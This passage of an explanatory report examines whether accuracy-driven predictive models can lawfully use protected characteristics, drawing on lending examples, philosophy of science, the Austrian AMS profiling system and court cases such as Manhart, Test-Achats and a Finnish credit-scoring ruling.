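# Neutral data analysis and the legal and ethical limits on assessing people: the problem and the response of value-sensitive design

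## How does analysing data about people differ from deciding about a person?

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies hold records of the people they have dealt with, and many use those records to make predictions about new people. They do this with a predictive model, a program that takes the facts on file about a person and estimates something not yet known, such as whether she will repay a loan or do well in a job. Such models are also used outside commerce. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, describe researchers who predicted which police officers were at risk of misconduct, so that those officers could get training and counselling first, and a New Zealand programme that used historic data on families to identify newborns at high risk of maltreatment.

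A model built only to predict will use any variable that improves its predictions. In this report, a *neutral analysis* is one that has accuracy as its sole standard and puts no variable off limits. Laws and moral norms rule some variables out of some decisions, even where the variable predicts correctly. Can people use a neutral analysis as it stands to make decisions about jobs, loans, insurance, benefits or liberty? If not, must they change the data, the model, the rule that turns a prediction into a decision, or the way they design such systems from the start? Value-sensitive design, a method that accounts for human values throughout the design of a technology, is one attempt at an answer.

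### A lender and its model

For example, a bank that lends to individuals has a file on each past borrower, with three relevant kinds of entry. The permitted variables, *X*, include income, existing debts, payment history and postcode. *A* is a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, which for simplicity takes only the values 0 and 1. The target variable, *Y*, is the outcome the bank cares about, and is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if she defaulted. This notation follows *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), an early paper on measuring discrimination in predictive models.

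The bank knows *Y* for past borrowers but not for a new applicant, so it uses a model to predict it. To build the model, the bank feeds the old files, outcomes included, to a learning algorithm. The algorithm tries a formula, compares its output with what the borrowers did, totals the errors according to a rule called a loss function, and adjusts the formula to reduce the total. After many rounds, this produces a function *f* that turns a new file into a score, *R* = *f*(*X*, *A*), which can be read as the probability that the applicant will repay. The bank then picks a threshold *t* and makes its decision *D*: it lends (*D* = 1) if *R* is above *t* and refuses (*D* = 0) if not. The procedure does not require a theory of why people repay. Nachbar (2021) points out in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* that a model of this type captures associations and is not meant to show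 what causes them.

Why would such a learner use *A*? A little algebra gives the reason. Consider all the applicants who look identical on *X*: same income, same debts, same everything. Suppose a share *q* of them have *A* = 1 and repay at the rate *p*₁, while the rest have *A* = 0 and repay at the rate *p*₀. A model that has access to *A* can score each group at its own rate. A model without *A* has to give everyone the same score, and the best it can do is the average of the two rates. If the loss function is squared error, a common choice, the single score adds

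*q*(1 − *q*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

to the average error per applicant. That amount is never negative, and when both groups are present it is zero only if they repay at exactly the same rate. Whenever a difference remains after *X* has done its work, then, using *A* reduces the error. (With few past borrowers the estimated rates are noisy and the gain can disappear, but large lenders have many past borrowers.)

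The formula does not include the cause of the difference. Using a gap in repayment to make predictions lowers the loss as much when the gap goes back to decades of wage discrimination as when it has an innocent explanation. The result can occur without anyone at the bank wanting it. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) traces the tendency to the structure of these programs, which search for correlations between the inputs and the target and, unlike traditional statistical models, do not start from a human hunch about causes.

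### Describing, predicting, allocating

The bank can do three different things with its files. First, it can describe a population, for example by reporting that among past borrowers, people with *A* = 1 repaid less often than people with *A* = 0. The bank can check this by counting. The statement is about rates, so any given borrower in either group may have repaid in full.

Predicting an individual's outcome goes beyond analysing data about a group. If the model is good, a score of 0.85 means that about 85 in 100 applicants with files like this one will repay. This applicant will either repay or default, and no amount of data about other people can remove the uncertainty about which she will do.

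Allocating a benefit or a burden is a different sort of act, because it changes somebody's situation. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024), in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, work through the loan case to show how much the decision needs besides the prediction. Let *p* be the probability of repayment, *α* the bank's profit if the applicant repays, *β* its loss if she defaults, and *γ* what it could earn by putting the money into another line of business. Lending has an expected value of *pα* − (1 − *p*)*β*, and refusing is worth *γ*. A bank that cares only about profit should therefore lend when

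*p* > (*β* + *γ*) / (*α* + *β*).

Only *p* comes from the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank makes 10 on a repaid loan, loses 90 on a default and makes 2 from the alternative investment. The threshold is then 92/100, or 0.92, so the bank rejects our applicant, whose score is 0.85. If the bank charges more interest, so that a repaid loan brings in 30, the threshold falls to about 0.77 and she gets the loan, even though the prediction and its accuracy are unchanged. This assumes that the higher rate does not itself make her more likely to default.

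This is also why accuracy is the wrong test for a decision. The bank can check a prediction against what later happens, but it can only judge a refusal as better or worse given its purpose and consequences. Scantamburlo and colleagues warn that a model tuned for accuracy that returns only "will repay" whenever repayment is more likely than not would approve far too many loans, because a default costs a real lender much more than a repaid loan earns.

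The bank's aim of profit is only one possible basis for allocating things, and even a perfect prediction doesn't determine which basis to use. Kuppler and colleagues separate the prediction step from the decision step and argue that the decision step needs its own principle, drawn from one of four families: equality, desert, need and efficiency. On their account, a bank that lends to the applicants most likely to repay is applying something close to desert. A public employment agency that could predict perfectly which job-seekers will find work without help would still have to choose a principle for allocating training places. Need would favour those with the worst prospects, while efficiency may favour those whose prospects a course would improve most, who could be different people. Similarly, in the police example, a high risk score led to counselling for an officer, but another department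 could have used the same score to decide whom to dismiss.

These two groups of researchers disagree about what the word "fair" should describe. Kuppler and colleagues apply it to predictions, whose errors should not vary systematically with a person's characteristics, and reserve "just" for decisions. Scantamburlo and colleagues think that only the whole system can be fair or unfair, since a prediction that nobody acts on affects no one. Each usage has some merit. If a model underrates women's chances of repaying a loan, the bank can find and fix that defect before it refuses any applicant. But a system that treats two groups fairly at one threshold may not do so at another, so inspecting the model alone cannot be enough. The dispute is partly about words, and on either view an accurate prediction does not settle how to allocate loans.

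Analysing data about people may not settle whether to make predictions at all. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that predictive models help only to the extent that they inform better decisions, and that the best remedy for a social problem sometimes involves no algorithm.

### Goals and side constraints

It might seem that the bank could treat the law as a financial cost, as it does interest rates. It would multiply the estimated chance of a lawsuit by the estimated damages, and use *A* whenever the extra profit exceeded this expected penalty.

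Nachbar argues that this misunderstands the structure of legal rules. He borrows a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 described certain rights as *side constraints*, meaning limits that hold whatever one might gain by breaking them. Goals are things we want more of, and we can give up some of one to get more of another. A side constraint has no output of its own and limits activities that have other purposes. Nachbar's example is farming, which exists to produce food. We may want farmers to produce it fairly, but it would be odd to say that agriculture exists to increase fairness and that food is the means. When the activity and the constraint conflict, the constraint always takes priority. It therefore has to be a threshold that people can meet and then stop thinking about. If fairness took priority over everything and had no upper limit, every farm and bank would end up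 existing to produce fairness.

Let *U* be the bank's profit and *V* the degree to which it breaks some rule. Treating the rule as a competing goal means maximising *U* − *λV*, where *λ* is the amount subtracted for each unit of violation. Treating it as a side constraint means maximising *U* only among policies for which *V* = 0. An engineer can often set *λ* high enough for both methods to give the same answer on today's figures. But if breaking the rule later becomes profitable enough to outweigh the penalty, only the side constraint will still prevent it.

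This picture fits actual law very well in the plain case. A US lender may not use race to decide on loans, and evidence that race would improve its forecasts does not exempt it. Nachbar also finds support in cases where a company's practice puts a racial group at a disadvantage. He says American courts ask about the company's reasons for the practice and do not weigh the harm against the benefit, even though one might expect them to. He concedes that a few courts have described such a comparison, but the one he discusses did not carry it out.

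European law is a harder case for him. A practice that disadvantages a protected group is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, and it is difficult to judge what is necessary without some comparison of ends and means. The law is probably best read as setting limits that profit cannot justify crossing, though locating some of those limits takes judgement about drawbacks and alternatives.

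The mathematics of constraints also leaves open what the constraint should be. Scantamburlo and colleagues write fairness as a condition on the bank's maximisation of profit, which resembles Nachbar's scheme. But their condition is statistical, for instance that both groups receive loans at equal rates, and they let the decision-maker choose how far to enforce it at the expense of profit. Nachbar's legal constraints mostly concern the reasons for a decision, and he denies that the law generally demands balanced results.

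A neutral analysis has a goal but no constraints on how that goal may be reached. More data and better algorithms will bring it closer to the goal, but somebody has to add the constraints from outside.

### The legal vocabulary

A *protected characteristic* is a trait on which the law restricts differential treatment. US credit law, for example, covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and receipt of public assistance. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that the trait as a legal category is distinct from the database column that records it, because the column may be missing or may contain only someone's inference about the trait.

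A *forbidden variable* is one that law or ethics rules out for a given decision, whether or not it helps predict the outcome. Whether a variable is forbidden depends on the decision. In the United States, for example, federal law bars health insurers and employers from discriminating on genetic information, while the rules for life insurers vary by state.

A *proxy* is a permitted variable that carries information about a forbidden one, as a postcode does about ethnicity in a segregated city. Because of proxies, deleting *A* from the bank's files seldom removes all the information about *A*. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because it suggests a family history of these cancers. If the model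 already included each applicant's genetic risk, adding membership would probably not improve its predictions, so membership is a proxy for genetic risk. Membership also correlates with race, but it would predict claims just as well in a model that already included race. On their analysis, the insurer is therefore not using membership as a proxy for race, even if Black applicants end up paying more.

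*Direct discrimination* is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. US law calls it disparate treatment, which *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) describes as intentional discrimination. One of the fifteen US enforcement actions collected in the paper was against the company iTutor, whose recruiting software allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The case ended in a settlement.

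*Indirect discrimination* occurs when a rule that does not mention a protected group puts that group at an unjustified disadvantage. The US term is disparate impact, and a claimant does not have to prove intent. Chien and colleagues include one such case against SafeRent Solutions, whose tenant-screening scores allegedly disadvantaged low-income Black and Hispanic applicants; that case also settled.

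Discrimination requires an unjustified disadvantage, so a gap between groups is not necessarily discrimination. If the bank's model refuses people with *A* = 1 more often than others, a European court may presume discrimination from the figures and require the bank to prove otherwise, as Grazioso and colleagues explain. But whether the disadvantage is justified depends on the context, and the court has to decide.

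## Can an analysis of data about people be neutral?

People who call a system neutral may mean at least four things: that nobody gave it a protected characteristic as an input, that its makers used accuracy as their only standard, that they made no value judgements, or that it gives equal results to different groups. Here, *neutral analysis* means only analysis built with accuracy as the sole standard.

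An analysis can have one of these properties without the others. If a bank deletes sex from its files, its model has no protected characteristic among its inputs, but it may still approve men and women at very different rates because their incomes and job histories differ. A bank that cares only about accuracy would put sex back whenever that improved its forecasts. A bank that wanted equal approval rates might also need to know applicants' sex, to set a separate threshold for each group. A lottery for loans would ignore everyone's characteristics and favour no group in the long run, but it would not predict who will repay. Choosing a lottery would also be a value judgement, because it would treat the ability to repay as irrelevant.

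Whether anyone can avoid value judgements altogether is less obvious. Philosophers of science were arguing about it long before banks used machine learning.

### The cost of a mistake

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set aside the familiar points that scientists have personal biases and choose their topics for moral reasons. Defenders of value-free science could reply that choosing a topic comes before the research, and that good scientists try to keep their biases out of it. Rudner wanted to show that value judgements belong to scientific method itself:

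1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as scientists.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We want far more evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill people. Statisticians also decide how much evidence to require when they pick a significance level, and Rudner quotes a textbook's statement that the usual levels are a matter of custom.

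The bank's lending threshold works the same way, since it depends on what a default would cost. So far the bank has counted only its own losses. If it also counted the harm to a family it wrongly refuses, it would set the threshold lower.

Critics have mostly attacked the first premise, arguing that analysts may not need to accept hypotheses at all. The bank's data team could report that an applicant has a 0.85 chance of repaying and leave the lending decision to the lending department. Rudner anticipated this reply. He answered that anyone who reports a probability of 0.85 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.85, and could be mistaken about that too.

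The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected this answer in 1956. He argued that assigning a probability only reflects how confident one is and isn't an act of acceptance. Jeffrey seems right about private states of mind, but a data team's report is a public act that other people rely on. The team has to decide when the model is good enough to release and how much to say about its uncertainty, and those decisions depend on what could go wrong. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by drawing a similar distinction between private and public decisions.

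### Choices inside the model

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), applies these arguments to machine learning. She sets aside biased data and commercial pressure, and argues that even an ideal engineer with no self-interest could not build a value-free program for use on real people. How accurate a program needs to be depends on its use. If a program that recognises human shapes will switch on the lights in an office, 70 per cent accuracy is a nuisance but acceptable. The engineer should demand near perfection if the same program will stop a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians.

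Johnson allows that a computer might come closer than a human scientist to the ideal reasoner that Jeffrey's reply requires. But most programs in use go on to classify people, so the reply would apply to few of them. Even where a program only reports a risk, the reporting may not stay separate from the decision. COMPAS, which scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending, leaves the decision to a judge, but Johnson cites evidence that such scores influence judges' rulings. She also points out that both sides in the dispute over COMPAS appeal to the consequences of mistakes. Critics stress the harm of wrongly labelling Black defendants as dangerous, while defenders argue that judges would be more biased without the tool.

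Johnson's other argument comes from the philosopher Helen Longino. Scientists often say that they choose between theories on purely scientific grounds, such as simplicity or consistency with accepted results. Longino replies that one could also prefer theories that are novel or that recognise more kinds of things, and that social values help determine which of these preferences scientists adopt. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 at the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should, and that many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. On Johnson's reading, treating everyone as one kind of patient was simple because researchers took the male body as the standard case.

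A defender of value-free science would be partly right to say that the dose was just wrong and that better science by ordinary standards would have caught the error. But no trial can check every subgroup, and researchers need some view of whose safety is at stake to decide which differences are worth the expense of checking.

The same problem arises with the loss function. Squared error treats overrating an applicant by ten points as just as bad as underrating her by ten. The choice of loss function would hardly matter with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, because several common ones lead to the true probabilities. But real data is limited, so the model will be wrong about some people, and the loss function influences which people. The results still aren't arbitrary, because borrowers either repay or they don't, and a model can be wrong about that whatever its makers value.

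### Choosing what to predict

The choice of target variable can matter more than anything else in the model. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. It used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for a programme offering more attention from nurses and doctors.

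The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, so they could compare the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The program still did its task well, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But cost is a poor measure of need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the hospital system spent about $1,800 less per person each year on Black patients, in part because they had worse access to care.

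In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome the models predicted. Black patients made up about 14 per cent of the highest-risk group when the models predicted total cost, and about 27 per cent when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the disparity by 84 per cent.

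The hospital's program was neutral in two of the four senses, because it left out race and its makers built it to predict accurately. It still gave unequal results to equally sick people. The makers would not have discovered this by improving its accuracy, because they measured accuracy by how well the program predicted cost.

### Three sources of bias

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had already proposed a way to sort such cases. They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. As in discrimination law, a gap between groups is not enough to show bias.

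*Preexisting bias* comes from society or from the designers' own attitudes. One example is unequal access to health care, which the hospital program picked up from spending records. *Technical bias* comes from the limits of the tools. Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine a database that matches organ donors with patients. If staff tend to choose from the first screen of names, patients on later screens lose out for no medical reason. *Emergent bias* appears only in use, when knowledge, values or users differ from what the designers assumed. For example, a bank might install a machine with long written instructions in an area where many people can't read.

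### The Austrian job-seeker system

In 2016, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a system to estimate job-seekers' chances of finding work, so that it could spend its training budget more efficiently. The system estimated each person's chance of getting at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months (the short-term target) and at least 180 days within two years (the long-term target). People with a short-term chance above 66 per cent went into a high group, those with a long-term chance below 25 per cent went into a low group, and everyone else went into a middle group, which was to get the most support. The AMS argued from experience that expensive programmes did little for people in the high and low groups. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group kept access to 90–95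 per cent of support measures but not to expensive specialist training. An adviser made the final decision.

Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, published the coefficients of a short-term model. The model adds up the coefficients that apply to a person and converts the total into a probability, so each coefficient multiplies the odds of finding work by a fixed factor:

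| Characteristic | Compared with | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Male | −0.14 | 0.87 |
| Aged 30–49 | Under 30 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| Aged 50 or over | Under 30 | −0.70 | 0.50 |
| Citizen of another EU country | Austrian citizen | +0.16 | 1.17 |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | Austrian citizen | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Care duties (women only) | No care duties | −0.15 | 0.86 |

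The AMS said that employment history had the strongest influence. A negative coefficient could sometimes lead to more support. A man with an estimated chance of 68 per cent would be in the high group, while a woman with an otherwise identical file would have a chance of about 65 per cent, so she would be in the middle group and get more support. At the lower boundary, a reduced estimate can push someone into the low group, where they get less support.

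The coefficients for women caused a public controversy. The AMS replied that its model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. According to this defence, employers treat women and older people worse, and the model only records the result. The head of the AMS similarly defended counting care duties only for women, because in the data these duties hardly affected men's prospects.

Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, examined the official documents and rejected the claim that the system was neutral. They observed that the law allowed the AMS to collect data on employers' hiring behaviour, but the model used none. Discrimination by an employer therefore appears in the model only as a low score for the job-seeker.

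All three of Friedman and Nissenbaum's sources of bias fit the case. Past discrimination in hiring is preexisting bias. The model also sorted all occupations into just two classes, production and services, and treated women as a single group even though employers in some sectors prefer them, which are technical simplifications. Emergent bias could have followed in use: if people in the low group got less training, fewer of them might find work, and the AMS would then update the model with data that seemed to confirm its predictions. (Advisers could depart from the scores, which would have weakened this effect.)

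The "harsh reality" defence also fails to show that people with poor chances should be shut out of the best training, even if the −0.14 correctly describes how women with given records fare. The model predicted who would find work, not who would benefit from a course. Austrian employment programmes have helped people with low prospects more than people with medium ones, so even the plan's efficiency was doubtful.

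Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, found that being female raised the score in the version of the system for young adults, though care duties lowered it sharply. Critics had mainly feared that the system would mark women down. The researchers rebuilt this version from published coefficients and used data on 678 people under 25 who had registered as job-seekers in Vienna in 2014. On the data they kept for testing, the model classified 67 per cent of people correctly. This is a poor result, because about two-thirds of the young people did not find work by the AMS's short-term definition, so a rule that predicted failure for everybody would have done about as well. Only half of those in the high group found work, against the 73 per cent reported in the model's documentation.

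Women in the test data found work more often than men, by 9 percentage points, but the model put them in the high group more often by 19 points. Among people who did not find work, the model was also more likely to have given women a high score, and so less support. Achterhold and colleagues suggest that young women may take more short-term jobs, which would count as success under a 90-day target. The sample was small and came from one city, and some of the people had already received support, so the test can't show how the full system would have performed across Austria.

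A dispute over data protection prevented the system from going into mandatory use. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned it from January 2021 unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, the authority objected that the law set out the AMS's tasks without authorising this kind of profiling. It also thought advisers might simply adopt the scores, and EU law restricts decisions based only on automated processing.

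The Federal Administrative Court, a lower court, annulled the ban in December 2020. Three years later, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside, and the lower court had to reconsider the case. On 1 September 2025, it again ruled for the AMS. According to PPC Land, the judges relied on the fact that advisers interviewed each job-seeker, were trained to assess people independently and could correct the scores. They distinguished the case from a 2023 European Court of Justice decision about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Under that decision, a score can itself count as an automated decision if it plays a decisive part in someone else's decision.

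Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) presents the ruling as support for the tool's continued use, although the AMS had deleted the system and its data in autumn 2020, after investing about €2.5 million, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said that it would not revive the project and that the court had certified that the AMS acted lawfully. The ruling supports him on data protection, but the court did not decide whether an employment service should give any weight to a person's sex or age.

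### The case for accuracy

Someone who favours neutral analysis can accept most of this and still think it is the best option. Accurate prediction is a legitimate aim that serves borrowers as well as the bank, since a loan they can't repay leaves them worse off. People can also check whether the predictions are accurate. Human advisers have values and make mistakes too, and their judgments are harder to check because they seldom write down how much weight they give to a client's age.

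The Austrian case supports this argument. The public could object to the −0.14 because it was written down. Achterhold and colleagues could run the model on people it had never scored, which nobody can do with an adviser's intuition. They conclude that people who build algorithms have to state their objectives explicitly, which opens long-hidden disparities to debate. Much of this depends on disclosure, however. The AMS at first published neither its data nor a detailed description of the model, and the researchers who tested the model years later had to work from a simplified reconstruction.

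Whether accuracy is a legal defence for using a forbidden variable is a separate question. But defenders of accuracy also object that legal limits make a model's output false. Suppose that two equally large groups of applicants look the same on paper, but 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other repay. If a regulator makes the bank give everyone a score of 85 per cent, the score is wrong as an estimate of either group's repayment rate.

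Whether the objection succeeds depends on the constraint. If the bank only deletes the group variable, its model will also give everyone 85 per cent, which is true of applicants with such files but less informative than two separate scores. If the bank has to approve both groups at equal rates, it can keep the scores and change only the thresholds, and a decision to lend is neither true nor false. The objection holds when somebody alters a score but still presents it as the best estimate of a probability. Constraints can also reduce accuracy, by varying amounts, but in the hospital example the correction brought the output closer to what doctors wanted to know.

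The objection has become part of American policy. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, aimed at state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. It singles out a 2024 Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which it says "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently. The order can't repeal state laws, but it directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge them in court, and the Justice Department set one up in January 2026. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

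The order's description of the Colorado law leaves out the word "unlawful." As enacted, the law defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, and it required companies to take reasonable care to prevent it. It did not require equal results, let alone false scores. A company afraid of being sued might still adjust its scores, and the order's "may" leaves room for that reading, but this is a prediction about how companies would react, and the order offers no evidence for it.

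## Which variables does the law forbid, and does accuracy excuse their use?

Whether the law forbids a variable depends on both the decision and who makes it. Women live longer than men on average, so an insurance company that sells a woman an annuity (a contract that pays a regular income for life) expects to pay her for longer. In most American states, it may therefore pay her less each month than a man of the same age. But the law forbids her employer to use the same statistic to charge her more for a workplace pension.

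*Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a textbook chapter, gives a historical reason for this patchwork. Congress passed separate laws for sectors such as employment, housing and credit because these sectors shape people's lives and discrimination in them had long held some groups back. Each law applies only to the organisations it specifies, so some decisions are not covered. According to the chapter, ride-hailing companies can avoid liability under employment law when they dismiss drivers over poor ratings, even if the ratings reflect passengers' prejudice.

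The UK's Equality Act protects only listed characteristics. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, give the example of a lender that rejects applicants for owning an Android phone. This may be unfair to careful borrowers with cheap phones, but neither spending habits nor poverty is a protected characteristic in British law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer list, which includes genetic features, but the directives that apply to employers and lenders through national law are narrower. They cover race and sex in both employment and services, but age and disability only in employment.

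The table lists the main rules on using a characteristic to someone's disadvantage. It leaves out narrow exceptions, such as hiring only women to play female roles.

| Characteristic | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Forbidden in employment and credit; mainly state law for insurance | Forbidden in employment, credit and insurance | Forbidden in employment, credit and insurance |
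| Sex | Forbidden in employment and credit; insurance rules vary by product and state | Forbidden in employment, credit and insurance | As in the EU, except for some insurance provided through work |
| Age | Forbidden in employment against people aged 40 or over; allowed in credit scoring on conditions; common in insurance | Employers must justify it; national law for credit and insurance | Employers must justify it; lenders and insurers may use it to assess risk, on reliable information |
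| Disability | Forbidden in employment, home loans and most health insurance pricing | Forbidden in employment; national law for credit and insurance | Forbidden in employment and credit; insurers may use it where reasonable, on reliable information |
| Genetic information | Forbidden in employment and health insurance; life insurance rules vary by state | Mostly national law | Not a protected characteristic; a voluntary code restricts insurers |

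Sentencing mostly falls outside these statutes. The US Constitution forbids judges from giving longer sentences because of race, but tools that estimate reoffending risk commonly use age. In England and Wales, the Equality Act's rules on public services do not apply to judicial decisions, and the probation service has long used a reoffending formula that includes age and sex. EU countries set their own sentencing rules, but since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned programs that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person.

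### Pension contributions in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran its own pension fund for about 2,000 women and 10,000 men. Men and women of the same age, seniority and salary got the same monthly pension. The department calculated from mortality tables and its own records that women would live a few years longer on average and so collect more payments. It therefore made women contribute 14.84 per cent more than men, and deducted the contributions from their pay.

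A group of women sued their employer in 1973 under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on discrimination at work, because it made women contribute more to their pensions than men. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that the higher charge was unlawful. Both sides accepted that women live longer than men on average, which the Court called "unquestionably true." But Title VII forbids discrimination against any *individual* because of sex, and many women die younger than the average man. Those women had taken home less pay throughout their careers and would get nothing in return. The Court likened this to rejecting a tall woman for a job that requires height because women are shorter on average, which is also unlawful.

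The department replied that it could not know in advance which women would die early. If women didn't pay extra, men as a class would subsidise them, which would be unfair to men. The amounts involved are easy to estimate if we assume that men and women earned the same on average. To raise the same total at a single rate, the department would have to charge everyone

(2,000 × 1.1484 + 10,000 × 1) / 12,000 ≈ 1.025

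times what men had been paying. Men would pay about 2.5 per cent more, and women about 11 per cent less.

The Court accepted that there would be a subsidy but did not think it unfair. Group insurance always makes better risks pay for worse ones. Unmarried workers, for example, help pay for the pensions of married workers, whose spouses may collect benefits too. We notice some of these subsidies only because we aren't used to them.

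The argument about individuals can't support the decision by itself. Many smokers outlive the average non-smoker, yet the Court did not suggest that insurers must ignore smoking. Sex was different because Congress had singled it out. The Court pointed out that actuaries could also find differences in life expectancy by race, and that nobody could read a law meant to make race irrelevant at work as allowing lower pay because of those differences.

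Finally, the department argued, correctly, that women's pensions cost more. Some US price discrimination laws let a seller justify different prices by showing different costs, but the Court found no such defence in Title VII. The ban therefore works as a side constraint that applies even when the cost difference is real, so better mortality tables would not have helped the department.

The Court limited the effects of its ruling. It refused to order refunds, because pension managers could reasonably have thought such charges were legal and sudden liabilities might endanger their funds. It also said that an employer could set aside equal sums for men and women and let them buy whatever pension they could get on the open market. Some employers instead offered a choice of insurers, all of which paid women less. The US Supreme Court (1983) ruled that this was also unlawful, in a case brought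 by an Arizona state employee.

### Sex in European insurance

Until 2012, accuracy could excuse the use of sex in insurance pricing under EU law. A 2004 directive required member states to stop insurers from charging men and women different premiums. But its Article 5(2) let states exempt types of insurance for which sex was "a determining factor" in the risk, as long as accurate, published and regularly updated data supported the difference. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two men challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU's highest court whether the exemption was valid.

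In March 2011, in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exemption in an EU directive that let member states allow different insurance premiums for men and women. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had argued that equal treatment means treating like cases alike, and that men and women are not alike if they pose different risks. The court replied that whether two cases are alike depends on the purpose of the law. The directive was meant to bring in equal premiums, so for its purposes men and women were comparable. An exemption with no end date would let states defeat that purpose indefinitely. The ruling took effect on 21 December 2012, to give insurers time to adjust.

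The court's reasoning was narrower than its result. It said that lawmakers may choose when to act and may phase in a rule, but that their measures must then serve the aim consistently. It did not find the statistics wrong, nor did it say that pricing by sex would have been illegal if the EU had never legislated on insurance.

Kokott (2010), the advocate general who advised the court on the case, had gone further, arguing that sex was only a convenient substitute for things that are harder to measure, such as people's work, diet, smoking and exercise. She added that it would be wrong for a health insurer to charge by skin colour even if skin colour helped to predict skin cancer, and she saw no reason to protect people less against sex discrimination than against race discrimination.

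The two arguments differ on whether a neutral analysis could justify using sex. If sex is objectionable because it is a crude substitute for people's habits, an insurer could answer by measuring those habits and showing that a gap between the sexes remained. That evidence would make no difference if using sex is wrong for the same reason as using race. The directive already took this stricter view of pregnancy, requiring insurers to spread its costs across both sexes even though only women can incur them.

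### A loan refusal in Finland

The closest real case to our bank's model comes from Finland. In July 2015, a man in his thirties who lived in a sparsely populated area tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender Svea Ekonomi refused him. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him it did not have to give a reason and later said it had relied on a score from an outside firm.

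The man had no record of missed payments, and nobody had asked about his income. The scoring system calculated the share of people in various groups who had bad credit records and awarded points accordingly. Men got fewer points than women, and native Finnish speakers got fewer than native speakers of Swedish, Finland's other national language. His age and place of residence also affected his score. He would have qualified for the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

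Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which found in March 2018 that Svea Ekonomi had discriminated against him on several grounds at once. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, describes this as direct discrimination. The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a fine of €100,000 if the company did not comply. Svea Ekonomi said that no outside body should define its lending criteria, but it did not appeal.

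The tribunal had different objections to the four variables:

- **Sex.** Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA (2020), summarises the ruling as a ban without exceptions. It made no difference that men in the data had worse credit records.
- **Mother tongue.** The tribunal found this especially objectionable, because scoring by language would in practice separate people along ethnic lines.
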